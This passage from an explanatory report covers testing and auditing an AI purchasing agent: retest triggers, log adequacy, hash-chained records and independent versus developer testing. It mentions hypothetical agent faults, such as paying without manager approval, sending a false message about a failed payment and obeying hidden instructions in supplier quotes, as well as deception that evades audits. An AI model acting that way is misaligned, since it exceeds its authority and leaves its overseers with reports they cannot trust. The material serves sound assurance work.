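2. The tester publishes a hash of the annex combined with a long random string. Anyone who later receives both can confirm that the annex is unchanged. The random string prevents outsiders from guessing predictable contents and comparing each guess with the hash.
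3. A reader whom neither the tester nor the developer chose compares a random sample of records with the published results and repeats some of the runs.

If 30 of the 300 injection records were false, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them only about 4% of the time. But if only one were false, the sample would have a 10% chance of including it. The reader should therefore also examine every failed and excluded run, where a wrong classification could most easily change the verdict.

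### Which changes call for a retest

Several parties can change the configuration after the tests. The developer edits prompts and adds tools. The model's provider can update the endpoint (the address the harness uses to reach the model) without telling anyone. The company's staff add suppliers and contracts every week.

| What changed | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model endpoint: a new model version, new settings or a different provider | Retest everything | The provider replaces the model behind the same name |
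| Prompts | Retest the criteria that depend on the model's judgement, with a few runs of the others | The developer rewrites the instructions on error messages |
| Tools: a new tool or a new version | Review which criteria apply, then retest those affected | A new price-comparison tool runs scripts, so the sandbox criterion now applies |
| Permissions: wider access | Retest the affected criteria | The agent may now pay from a second account |
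| Permissions: narrower access | Record the change after a few normal orders | The bank lowers the daily payment limit |
| Data: a new source or input route | Retest the affected criteria | Suppliers can now send the agent chat messages |
| Data: routine updates | Record the change | The company adds a supplier to the approved list |

The exhaustive check of the payment function is the one result that remains valid after a change of model. It did not involve the model, so it holds as long as the function's code and settings stay the same. When the harness or a safeguard changes, the tester identifies the criteria that rely on the changed part and repeats those tests, just as for a change to a tool.

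The first round took 689 runs. After a prompt change, retesting the third and sixth criteria takes 310 runs, plus a few for the others. The saving gives the developer a reason to describe a change as minor, so the buyer and tester should agree on a table like this one before the first release. If a change fits none of the rows, the tester should classify it.

Silent changes to the endpoint are the hardest to notice. The company can repeat the tester's small set of comparison orders every week. This would probably reveal a new model, but a fault that appears in 1% of orders could go unnoticed for months. A contract that requires the provider to announce changes would also help.

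Retesting also gives faulty versions more chances to pass by luck. If the developer submits twelve faulty versions in a year and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 46%. Each report should therefore list the earlier versions tested and their results.

### Three rules for when evidence expires

| Scheme | Changes that end validity | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| AgentStripes | A new release; for run-based ratings that depend on the model, also a changed endpoint | Reassessment before any reuse after twelve months |
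| AIUC-1 | Not part of the timetable compared here | Twelve months, with technical tests at least every three months |
| Autonomy certificates (proposal) | A change to the agent's technical specifications or its environment | None proposed |

Naik and colleagues' rule is easy to apply because nobody has to judge whether a release matters. It is also expensive, because a developer with weekly releases would need 52 assessments a year, including some for releases that only correct spelling.

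AIUC-1 has a more predictable timetable. The Cloud Security Alliance describes quarterly tests and an annual review of controls. But if the developer replaces the model the day after a quarterly test, almost three months can pass before the next one. The company makes 400 large purchases a year, so it would make about 100 in that time. A buyer can close this gap by requiring a retest after the changes listed above.

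Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a certificate that sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The purchasing agent would belong at the fourth level, where it involves its user only to resolve obstacles or approve consequential actions.

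To get the certificate, the developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays within the autonomy level. An outside body then runs private tests. If the model, prompts, tools or environment change, the developer has to renew the certificate through the same procedure. A new tool that edits a database, for example, creates new situations in which the agent should ask for approval. The body can review minor updates faster.

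The evaluation method they suggest can give the same level to an agent that always waits for approval and one that sometimes pays without it. Testers first run the agent without a user, then add more help in each round until the agent completes enough of its tasks. On a set of orders above EUR 5,000 with a pass mark of 90%, an agent that always waits for approval completes nothing in the first round and everything once a user can approve orders, so it gets level four. An agent that pays without approval in one run out of ten completes only 10% in the first round, so it also gets level four. A certificate for the purchasing agent would therefore need a separate count of unapproved payments.

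A test result needs a time limit because attackers invent new methods and suppliers redesign their websites even if nobody changes the agent. It should also expire after a serious change, which can happen before the time limit is reached. The purchasing agent's expiry conditions include both rules and add violations in production, which can disprove a result as early as the day after the test.

### What a log must contain to show that a criterion held

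Real orders can add to the test evidence. If the company makes 400 purchases above EUR 5,000 in a year without an unapproved payment, the bound on the failure rate for similar purchases is about 0.75%, compared with 2.2% from the tests, assuming the purchases are independent. This bound depends on a log from which someone can confirm that the criterion held for each purchase.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, defines when a record can settle a yes-or-no question about specific events. Let E be the record and D the true answer. The record is adequate if there is a procedure f that gives the right answer in every case the question covers:

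f(E) = D

No such procedure exists if two situations with different answers can leave the same record. For example, the harness might have written the log entry "10:02, payment, EUR 8,400, permitted" after a manager approved the desks at EUR 8,400, or after it wrongly accepted an approval for the old offer of EUR 8,000.

Janssen argues that the record needs two additions. One is a classification of the events, such as which person counts as an authorised manager. The other is the relation between them, such as a link from the approval to the exact offer. The questions below adapt his examples to the purchasing agent:

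| Question | What a bare log leaves out |
|---|---|
| Did an authorised manager approve this payment? | The manager's authority at that moment, and the offer to which the approval applied |
| Could someone have stopped the order? | Who could use the stop command, and how much time they had before the money left |
| Did one supplier's prices reach another? | Which data was confidential, and whether the message was based on it |

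The evidence set from Koch and Wellbrock covers most of the first row. The third row is harder to cover because the model reads the prices and writes the message, and a tester cannot use a log to trace information through the model. Instead, the tester can put a distinctive false price in one supplier's contract and search the agent's messages to other suppliers for that price.

According to Janssen, the two additions are necessary, but a log with both can still be false or incomplete. He plans an experiment in which three panels of experts answer the same questions from a bare log, a log with relations, or a log with relations and classifications. He has not yet reported results, so the case for the criterion rests on its logic.

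### What DEMM-Bench measured

A buyer may be tempted to accept a log because it exists and has the right format. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, tested how often such a check would accept an inadequate record. The benchmark asks whether a record establishes eight properties of a decision:

- who acted
- on whose authority
- what action took place, and within what limits
- which policy applied
- what evidence or reasoning supported the decision
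- which data and resources the agent used
- which versions of the model, prompt and tools were active
- how strongly someone can verify all this

Solozobov generated synthetic records of eight kinds, including activity traces, chains of delegated authority and logs from a tool firewall. Each kind appears once in complete form and seven times with a defect, such as a missing approval chain, a missing policy or conflicting identities. This gives 64 cases, of which only the eight complete ones are adequate. The main measure is:

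overclaim rate = inadequate records accepted as adequate / all records judged

| Check | Records accepted | Wrongly accepted | Overclaim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trace of the decision exists | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| The record has a valid format | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| A signed or chained ledger entry exists | 40 | 32 | 50% |
| All four types of document on a checklist exist | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| The record passes a validator for its own kind | 8 | 0 | 0% |
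| A scorer examines each property | 8 | 0 | 0% |

The first three checks accepted every record with a missing approval chain, a missing policy or conflicting identities. The purchasing agent's log could therefore pass as proof of a manager's approval even if it recorded no approval.

The percentages depend heavily on the benchmark's design. Seven-eighths of the cases have defects, so a check that accepted everything would be wrong 87.5% of the time, and a smaller share of defective cases would give lower rates. The labels also come from Solozobov's own rules. The benchmark is good evidence that a log can be present and correctly formatted but still inadequate, but it does not measure how often real logs are inadequate.

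The scorer that examines each property made no overclaims, but it classified only 56% of the properties correctly. Its accuracy was lowest, at 25%, for the action and its limits. It could reject an inadequate log but often misidentified what was wrong with it. An auditor of the purchasing agent should therefore trace some payments by hand, from the employee's request to the bank statement.

### What AIREP records for each decision

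Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, proposes a format that separates four events which an ordinary log may combine into one entry. For the desks at EUR 8,400, the records could be:

| Record | What it reports | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | What the control software decided, and on what policy basis | Release the payment, because a manager approved it |
| Control | Whether someone sent or received the instruction | The harness sent the instruction and the payment system received it |
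| Execution | What the executing system says it did | The payment system reports a transfer of EUR 8,400 |
| Effect | What someone observed afterwards | The bank statement shows one transfer of EUR 8,400 |

The Control record contains a hash of the authorised action, and the Execution record contains a hash of the action carried out. If the agent pays EUR 8,900 instead of the authorised EUR 8,400, the hashes differ. The Effect record is separate because matching hashes don't prove that money moved. It also shows whether the observer was independent of the system that acted.

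This separation would have exposed the purchasing agent's faulty message about the chairs. The Execution record would list the payment as failed, while an Effect record from the bank would show that EUR 1,200 had left the account. If nobody had supplied an Effect record, AIREP's comparison software would mark it as missing instead of treating its absence as a sign that all went well.

The format names the policy behind a decision but does not require a copy of the exact policy in force. The company would have to add the approval limit and the version of the supplier list so that an auditor could later check the decision against them.

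AIREP is also experimental. An outside developer's verification software agreed with 17 of 18 expected results, although the developer had received the answers with the test material. No outside party's verifier has yet checked another outside party's records under the same version.

### Why the developer's own logs need checks

The developer usually keeps the agent's logs and benefits if they look clean. It could delete an embarrassing entry, change an amount or add an approval afterwards. A hash chain makes such edits easier to detect. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so the hash of record k depends on every earlier record:

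hₖ = H(recordₖ, hₖ₋₁)

If someone changes the tenth record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the eleventh. But a developer that controls the whole log can recompute every later hash, or delete the last fifty records, and still have a consistent chain. Abak therefore defines three levels of assurance. The first requires the record to have a valid structure and consistent hashes. The second adds a signature from a key the verifier has accepted. The third requires an independent witness to sign the latest hash, along with the chain's length and the time.

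The buyer could act as the witness by having the developer send it the latest hash every night. The developer could then no longer rewrite last month's entries unnoticed, but it could still alter today's entries before sending the hash. None of the three levels can prevent the developer from signing a false record or failing to record an event.

Test runs submitted by developers need similar checks. Naik and colleagues require hashes that tie the records to the assessed version of the code. If the agent can be run, the assessor also repeats a random sample of the scenarios. Under their scheme, records that fail these checks count only as documentation.

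The best protection against omissions from the agent's log is a record that someone else keeps. The bank's statement lists every payment from the company's account, and the suppliers have their own order confirmations. If the statement lists 412 payments and the agent's log lists 411, the auditor can investigate the missing payment.

Even complete and accurate logs cover only what happened. If no supplier hid an instruction in a quote last year, twelve months of clean records are no evidence that the agent would resist one. If nobody used the stop command, the log can't show whether it works. Logs also provide little evidence about rare situations in ordinary work, such as an out-of-office reply from the manager, which the agent received for perhaps two of 400 large purchases.

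The company should count both the violations of each criterion and the occasions on which it could have been violated. For the approval criterion, these occasions are payments above EUR 5,000. For the injection criterion, they are hidden instructions that reached the model, though the company can count only those that someone later recognised. If a criterion had few or no such occasions, the next round of tests has to create them deliberately. Unusual events from the log, such as a supplier changing its bank details in the middle of an order, are good material for new test scenarios.

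## How independent evidence differs from developer self-certification

The purchasing agent's developer might tell a buyer that it has already tested the approval step and that an outside test would add nothing. To judge this claim, the buyer has to ask how strong the developer's evidence is as well as who produced it. An outsider's evidence isn't always better, though people often assume it is. For example, a developer's published test that anyone can repeat can be stronger evidence than a report from an outsider who confirmed that the manual mentions approvals but never placed an order.

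### Strength and source

Evidence about the approval step can take at least four forms, and either party can produce each of them:

| Form | From the developer | From an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Document | The manual says that payments above EUR 5,000 wait for a manager | A consultant confirms that the manual says so |
| Code | The developer points to the approval function | An engineer reads the function and looks for ways around it |
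| One run | A recorded demonstration in which an EUR 8,000 order waits | A tester places the order and checks the bank ledger |
| Repeated runs | Records of 300 orders, with everything needed to repeat them | A laboratory runs 300 orders of its own |

Evidence lower in the table is more likely to reveal a fault, and evidence in the right-hand column makes the buyer less dependent on a company that benefits if the agent passes.

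A simple model combines the two. Let q be the chance that a check reveals a fault if there is one, and h the chance that the party doing the check reports a fault it has found. A faulty agent then gets a clean report with probability 1 − qh. If a sound agent always gets a clean report, such a report changes the odds that the agent is faulty as follows:

new odds = old odds × (1 − qh)

Suppose an outsider reviewing the manual finds 20% of faults and reports all of them. The developer's tests find 90% of faults, but the developer reports only 70% of those. A buyer who initially thinks a fault is 50% likely would lower that estimate to 44% if the outsider reports no fault, or to 27% if the developer reports none. If an outsider ran the developer's tests and reported everything, a report of no faults would lower the estimate from 50% to 9%.

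With these invented figures, the developer's tests are better evidence than the outsider's review if the developer would report more than 22% of the faults it finds. A buyer can't assume even that, because in the Gujarat pollution trial, auditors hired by the plants reported at most about one violation in eight.

Making a test repeatable raises h, because anyone who repeats it could expose a hidden failure, but it does not raise q. If the developer's test never tries the company card saved in the browser, everyone who repeats it will get the same misleading pass.

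### The evidence levels of AgentStripes

AgentStripes, the rating scheme for agent releases, gives each safeguard a rating from 0 to 3 and a separate evidence level, which depends on the source of the evidence:

| Level | Source | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nobody could assess the safeguard | 0 |
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 |
| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, after integrity checks | 0.85 |
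| E4 | A published test suite that anyone can run again | 0.95 |
| E5a | The assessor's own test environment | 1.00 |
| E5b | Tests by a third party independent of the developer and the assessor | 1.00 |

Levels E3 and E4 are first-party evidence, but both count for more than an outsider's reading of the documentation or code. At E4, the reader does not have to trust the developer's records because the test can be repeated.

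The score for a safeguard is:

score = (rating / 3) × credit

A strong approval step that is described only in the manual scores 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, while an adequate one that assessors found in the code scores 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47. Because a safeguard that is only documented can score higher than one found in the code, Naik and colleagues also report the ratings and evidence levels separately, and a buyer should ask for both.

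E5a and E5b receive the same credit because credit measures how strong a check is. Independence affects only how many stripes a release can earn. Safety behaviours shown at E3 allow at most four stripes, those shown at E4 or E5a allow at most six, and the seventh stripe requires all of them to be shown at E5b. A developer that fabricates its run records and escapes detection could therefore still earn four stripes.

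In the trial on 30 public repositories, the lack of runs capped every release at two stripes. Twelve levels also remained undetermined because the judges did not see all the relevant material. Three language models judged each release from a selection of its files, up to 90,000 characters long. In 15 repositories, they could not rate at least one required safeguard. Each time, the material they said they needed was in the release but not in the selection. It was usually a code file, such as the one that sets the step limit.

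When the selection of files changed, the judges' verdicts agreed with the earlier ones on only 11 of 22 levels, about what chance would produce (κ = 0.09, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). When a new panel of judges saw the same files as before, κ was 0.79. An outsider's verdict from reading files can therefore depend heavily on which files the outsider received, and the developer often chooses them.

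Some safeguards are also much easier to judge from code than others. The judges mostly agreed on which releases fell short on approval (0.82, where 1 is full agreement) and on code isolation (0.88). Their agreement was only 0.42 on separating untrusted input and 0.25 on reporting failures. A buyer who can run only a few tests should probably use them on these last two criteria. A tester discovered the purchasing agent's false message about a failed payment only by interrupting the bank's reply.

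Naik and colleagues call the credits uncalibrated and do not intend a level to serve as evidence of conformity, a certification or grounds for accepting an agent for deployment. All the judges in the trial came from one model family, and no human rated the releases. The order of the levels is useful when asking a developer what supports each claim, but a credit of 0.95 does not mean a claim has a 95% chance of being true.

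### The four AI Assurance Levels

AgentStripes rates one release, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of whole companies that develop the most capable models. Outsiders carry out the audits at every level, and the levels differ in how much the auditors must take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
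|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; remote access to several model versions and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view of the systems' internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
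| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that the designers of the checks did not know |

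At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements at face value. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not call this an audit, but consider it more meaningful than self-assessment alone. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations and check that the model they examine is the one in use.

For the purchasing agent, AAL-1 would resemble a three-week test of whatever copy the developer supplies. The tester would take the developer's word that customers get the same version. In a test closer to AAL-2, the tester would compare the copy with the production system, repeat some of the developer's tests, and interview the engineers about how they decide on releases. Both are third-party tests, but only the second would catch a developer that supplied a specially prepared copy.

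In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. They thought the two highest levels might be feasible in 2027 if large investments began soon. Several of them work at organisations that assess or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, and would benefit from more demand for audits. That is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing they recommend, but it hardly affects their point that an auditor with little access has to trust the company.

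### A direct comparison of a builder's tests with outside tests

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) reports an experiment that measured what a separate tester adds. It ran the builder's own tests and the separate tester's tests against the same faults. The experiment examined programs that a coding agent had written, so it did not test how an agent behaves while running.

The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received a specification with ten requirements and a few sample tests. It wrote a program and its own tests, and revised both until everything passed. A verifier then wrote a separate set of tests. In the main arrangement, the verifier was the same model in a new conversation, with no access to the builder's reasoning or tests. It worked first from the specification alone and then with the code in view. Sion and April repeated this five times for each of three small services,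 which handled documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans.

To measure detection, they used 46 faulty versions of the services, each with one planted fault. They also recorded how often each set of tests would have blocked the release of a correct program:

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected | Correct programs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | 85.1% | 0 of 15 |
| Same model, from the specification only | 90.6% | 13 of 15 |
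| Same model, with the code in view | 93.7% | 11 of 15 |
| Same model, both phases | 95.4% | 14 of 15 |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 85.1% | 4 of 15 |

The two-phase verifier detected 11 of the 46 faults more often than the builder did, and the builder detected one fault more often than the verifier did. They detected the other 34 equally often. A result this lopsided would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.006, corrected for two comparisons). The advantage came from two of the services, since both sets of tests found the same 14 of 15 faults in the loans service.

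The faults the builder missed were subtle. In the payments service, each request carries a key that prevents a repeated request from causing a second payment. The builder correctly linked the key to the user but never tested this link. One planted fault linked the key to the login session instead, so a user who logged in again and retried could pay twice. The builder's tests missed this fault and a similar one in all ten attempts, while the verifier's tests caught them in six.

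The builder's own tests were incomplete, but it had neither cheated nor misread the specification, because all its final programs passed a hidden set of tests. An honest developer of a purchasing agent could also have incomplete tests if its engineers handled an unusual payment route correctly in the first release and never wrote a test for it. A later edit could then break that route without any test failing.

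Working from the specification alone, the verifier also reported at least one ambiguity in 91% of runs. In every two-phase run on the payments service, it flagged that it was unclear whether an empty key was valid, a point Sion and April had deliberately left open. The builder never flagged this. Someone reading the purchasing agent's rules for the first time might similarly ask whether EUR 5,000 includes tax.

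### Why the outside tests blocked correct programs

The two-phase verifier's tests blocked 14 of 15 correct programs, partly because of a fault in the researchers' own test software. Some tests were meant to run several times with different inputs, but the software ran them without any, so they failed on every program, including the correct reference version. This fault accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that the researchers had counted as invalid.

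After they fixed the fault and scored the tests again, the two-phase tests still blocked eight correct programs. Truly wrong tests were rare, at 0.7% to 2.3% of those the verifiers wrote, but a single failed test was enough to block a release. If each of 100 tests has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

Even when Sion and April left out all invalid tests, the remaining tests blocked two correct programs. These tests required the program to accept passwords made of characters that a computer cannot encode. The specification did not mention such passwords, so rejecting them was not an error.

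In one case, the builder noticed that the test software was at fault and left its program unchanged. An agent's developer should get the same chance to dispute a failure in an outside test. For example, if the tester reports that the purchasing agent refused a valid order, the developer may be able to show that the supplier had left the approved list that morning. The tester can also run every test on a version known to be correct and, for each failure, name the requirement the agent violated.

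The experiment used only small services. Nobody stood to gain from a pass, so the results concern blind spots rather than commercial pressure. GPT-5.5 found fewer faults than the verifier that shared the builder's model, but the experiment compared only one pair of models, so the difference could come from ability as much as from provider. An outside tester may still sometimes need a different model.

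A buyer could run a similar comparison on a deployed agent by giving the developer's test team and an outside laboratory identical copies and recording the faults each one finds. The overlap then gives a rough estimate of how many faults there are in total. If the developer finds 8, the laboratory finds 9, and 6 are the same, the estimate is:

8 × 9 / 6 = 12 faults

Together the two teams have found 11 different faults, so about one remains. The formula assumes that they find faults independently of each other, but both are more likely to find the easy ones, so the true number is probably higher.

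### The case for self-certification

The strongest argument for letting developers certify their own agents is that they know those agents best. The Frontier Model Forum points out that teams inside a company have deep knowledge of its systems. These teams can also examine parts that outsiders never see. The outside tester of the purchasing agent had to leave the stop command undetermined because the test copy lacked it, whereas the developer could have tested it in an afternoon.

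However, the outside tester lacked access only because the developer had not provided it. If a developer could withhold access and then argue that only its own tests are complete, it would benefit from being uncooperative. It is harder to hand over experience, such as an engineer's memory of which payment routes have caused trouble. The tester can interview the engineers and ask for a list of past faults, but will probably still miss something.

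A developer can also test more often than an outsider. If the purchasing agent has a new release every week and an outsider tests it once a quarter, twelve of every thirteen releases reach customers without an outside test. The developer's automatic tests can run before every release, so they are worth keeping. An outsider can make them more credible by repeating a random sample each quarter and adding new scenarios. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar mix of periodic in-depth assessments, reviews after major changes and automatic monitoring.

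Cost is a serious objection to outside testing, especially for small companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 engagement costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and the highest levels cost several million dollars a year. The purchasing agent's account holds EUR 200,000, so an audit on that scale could cost more than the largest possible loss. Testing a single purchasing agent should be much cheaper than auditing a frontier AI company, and buyers can share the bill. If forty buyers split the bill for a EUR 60,000 test, each pays EUR 1,500. Each buyer would still need a short check of its own approval limit and supplier list.

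The builder's tests in Sion and April's experiment blocked no correct program, but a wrong result from an outside tester can delay a release and damage a developer's reputation. Giving developers a right of reply reduces this problem, although it takes time.

Access, speed and low cost are good reasons for developers to test their own agents, but none of them requires the buyer to accept the results unchecked. Brundage and colleagues point to the poor record of companies "checking their own homework" in other industries. Even an honest developer may miss faults that lie outside the scenarios it chose to test.

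### Confirming the developer's tests or using different ones

An outsider can examine the developer's own tests or use other methods to test the same claim. The Frontier Model Forum calls the first approach confirmation, which it divides into three activities, and the second robustness.

In replication testing, an outsider reruns the developer's tests. This requires almost the same version of the agent and the exact prompts and scoring rules. Because a full repeat is expensive, the Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Replication can expose errors in the test software, as well as results that change when someone slightly rewords a prompt.

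Some disagreement is normal because agents behave partly at random. Suppose the developer reports no unapproved payments in 300 runs and the outsider finds three in 100. If both had tested the same agent in the same way, the chance that all three failures would fall among the outsider's 100 runs is:

(100 × 99 × 98) / (400 × 399 × 398) = 1.5%

Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, so the outsider should check whether the developer tested a different version, scored the runs differently or left out failures.

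In a methodology review, a reviewer examines whether a test measures what the developer claims it does. The reviewer might notice that all 300 orders used the payment function and none used the saved company card. A review takes less work than repeating the runs, but it cannot find errors that appear only when the tests run.

A holistic review checks whether the developer's results support its conclusion. If the developer writes that unapproved payments are impossible because it has never seen one, the reviewer should object. However, the Forum warns that documents describe the intended design and may reveal little about how the system works under stress.

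None of these activities is designed to find what the developer never thought of. An outside tester needs different methods to do that, such as its own scenarios or attacks. Confidence in a conclusion grows if several parties reach it by different methods. If they disagree, the reason may be hard to find, since the agent, the method and the scoring could all have contributed.

The order of work also matters. In Sion and April's experiment, the two-phase verifier wrote some tests before seeing the code and others afterward. Counting each fault once per repetition, 27 detections came only from the early tests, 7 only from the later tests, and 186 from both. An outsider testing the purchasing agent should therefore write a first set of scenarios from the criteria before reading the developer's code and tests.

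How an outside tester should divide its budget between repeating the developer's tests and writing new ones depends on the criterion. The approval rule is exact and the developer has detailed records, so the tester can repeat a sample of the developer's tests and add scenarios for any payment route they missed. Repeating the developer's attacks adds little when testing for hidden instructions in supplier texts, because a real attacker will write new ones.

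The Forum's advice reflects its members' interests as developers. The Forum recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", with assessors given only the minimum information they need. A buyer can use the Forum's categories and still insist on broader access.

### What the law accepts

A developer's own assessment is often legally sufficient. Article 43 of the European Union's AI Act provides two main ways to assess AI systems for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, then declares that the AI system conforms. Under the other procedure, both are examined by a notified body, which is an outside organisation that a member state has designated for this work.

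For most of these uses, the provider follows internal control. But biometric systems, such as those that identify people from a distance, need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied recognised European standards or specifications, in which case it may choose either route.

The EU has also given providers more time by moving the deadline for the Act's Annex III requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. The outside bodies are still preparing. BSI announced a pilot assessment for high-risk biometric systems in October 2026, but it cannot yet lead to formal certification because BSI is not a notified body. DEKRA, a competitor, obtained accreditation for such assessments in March but has not announced designation as a notified body either.

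An agent that buys office chairs is probably not high-risk under the Act, so neither route would apply to it. A similar agent used to rank job applicants would probably be high-risk, but its provider could still assess it without an outside assessor. In both cases, a buyer who wants independent tests has to require them in the contract.

Even assessment by a notified body does not guarantee strong evidence about a runtime criterion. The assessment centres on documentation and the quality management system, and covers model capabilities and datasets where applicable. Voluntary schemes can be closer to what a buyer needs. For example, BSI also offers a test of finished applications built on language models, including their prompts and safeguards. But the measures that Biometric Update lists, such as correct answers and toxicity, would not show whether an agent waits for approval before making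 a payment. A voluntary certificate also cannot replace an assessment that the law requires.

Other jurisdictions rely on self-assessment too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a draft working paper, covers laws, guidance, strategies and bills in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. It lists 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI. Of these, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because the instrument offers a choice. Only six of the 136 are in binding law, and two of those place an evaluation duty on the model's developer, one in the EU and one in South Korea.

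Most of the provisions specify a type of test but not what counts as a pass. Only four include controllability testing, which means testing whether people can stop or override a system. Three of these are in a framework from the Australian state of New South Wales, and one is in Indian guidelines. A developer could therefore comply with many of these rules without producing any evidence about its system's stop command.

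Outside checks, where they exist, often come from older forms of supervision, such as banking regulation. For example, guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates calls for qualified outsiders to review the cybersecurity of financial institutions' AI suppliers every year. A bank may therefore face stricter expectations than a furniture shop that buys the same AI purchasing agent.

These figures count provisions, so a minor guideline has the same weight as a statute, and they do not show how often companies assess themselves. A broader survey, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), also points to weak verification. It assessed 24 countries from public information and found most of them weaker in evaluation, verification and compliance than in institutions. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for limiting AI systems' permissions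 and controlling their deployment.

### What each kind of evidence supports

The table below compares the main kinds of evidence for the purchasing agent's approval step. The last two rows would apply only if the agent had a high-risk use under the AI Act.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's declaration without records | The developer has made a claim that a contract can hold it to | Whether anyone has tested the step |
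| Outsider's review of the manual and policies | The developer intends large payments to wait | Whether the release works as the manual says |
| Outsider's reading of the code | The step exists, and the reader found no way around it | Whether it is on in production, and what is in the files the reader did not see |
| Developer's run records, tied to the release | The step worked in the runs that the developer submitted | Failed runs that the developer left out, and situations it never tried |
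| Developer's published tests, repeated by an outsider | The reported results are genuine for those situations | Situations missing from the tests |
| Outsider's own tests on a faithful copy | The step held in situations that the developer did not choose, within the limits set by the number of runs | Differences from production, later changes and attacks that nobody tried |
| Developer's tests at every release, plus an outsider's new tests every quarter | The step still works after routine changes, and someone else looks for gaps regularly | Faults that both parties overlook |
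| EU declaration after internal control | The provider takes legal responsibility for conformity with the Act | Whether an outsider has checked anything |
| Certificate from a notified body | A designated outsider has examined the documentation and the quality management system | Whether payments wait in this buyer's configuration |
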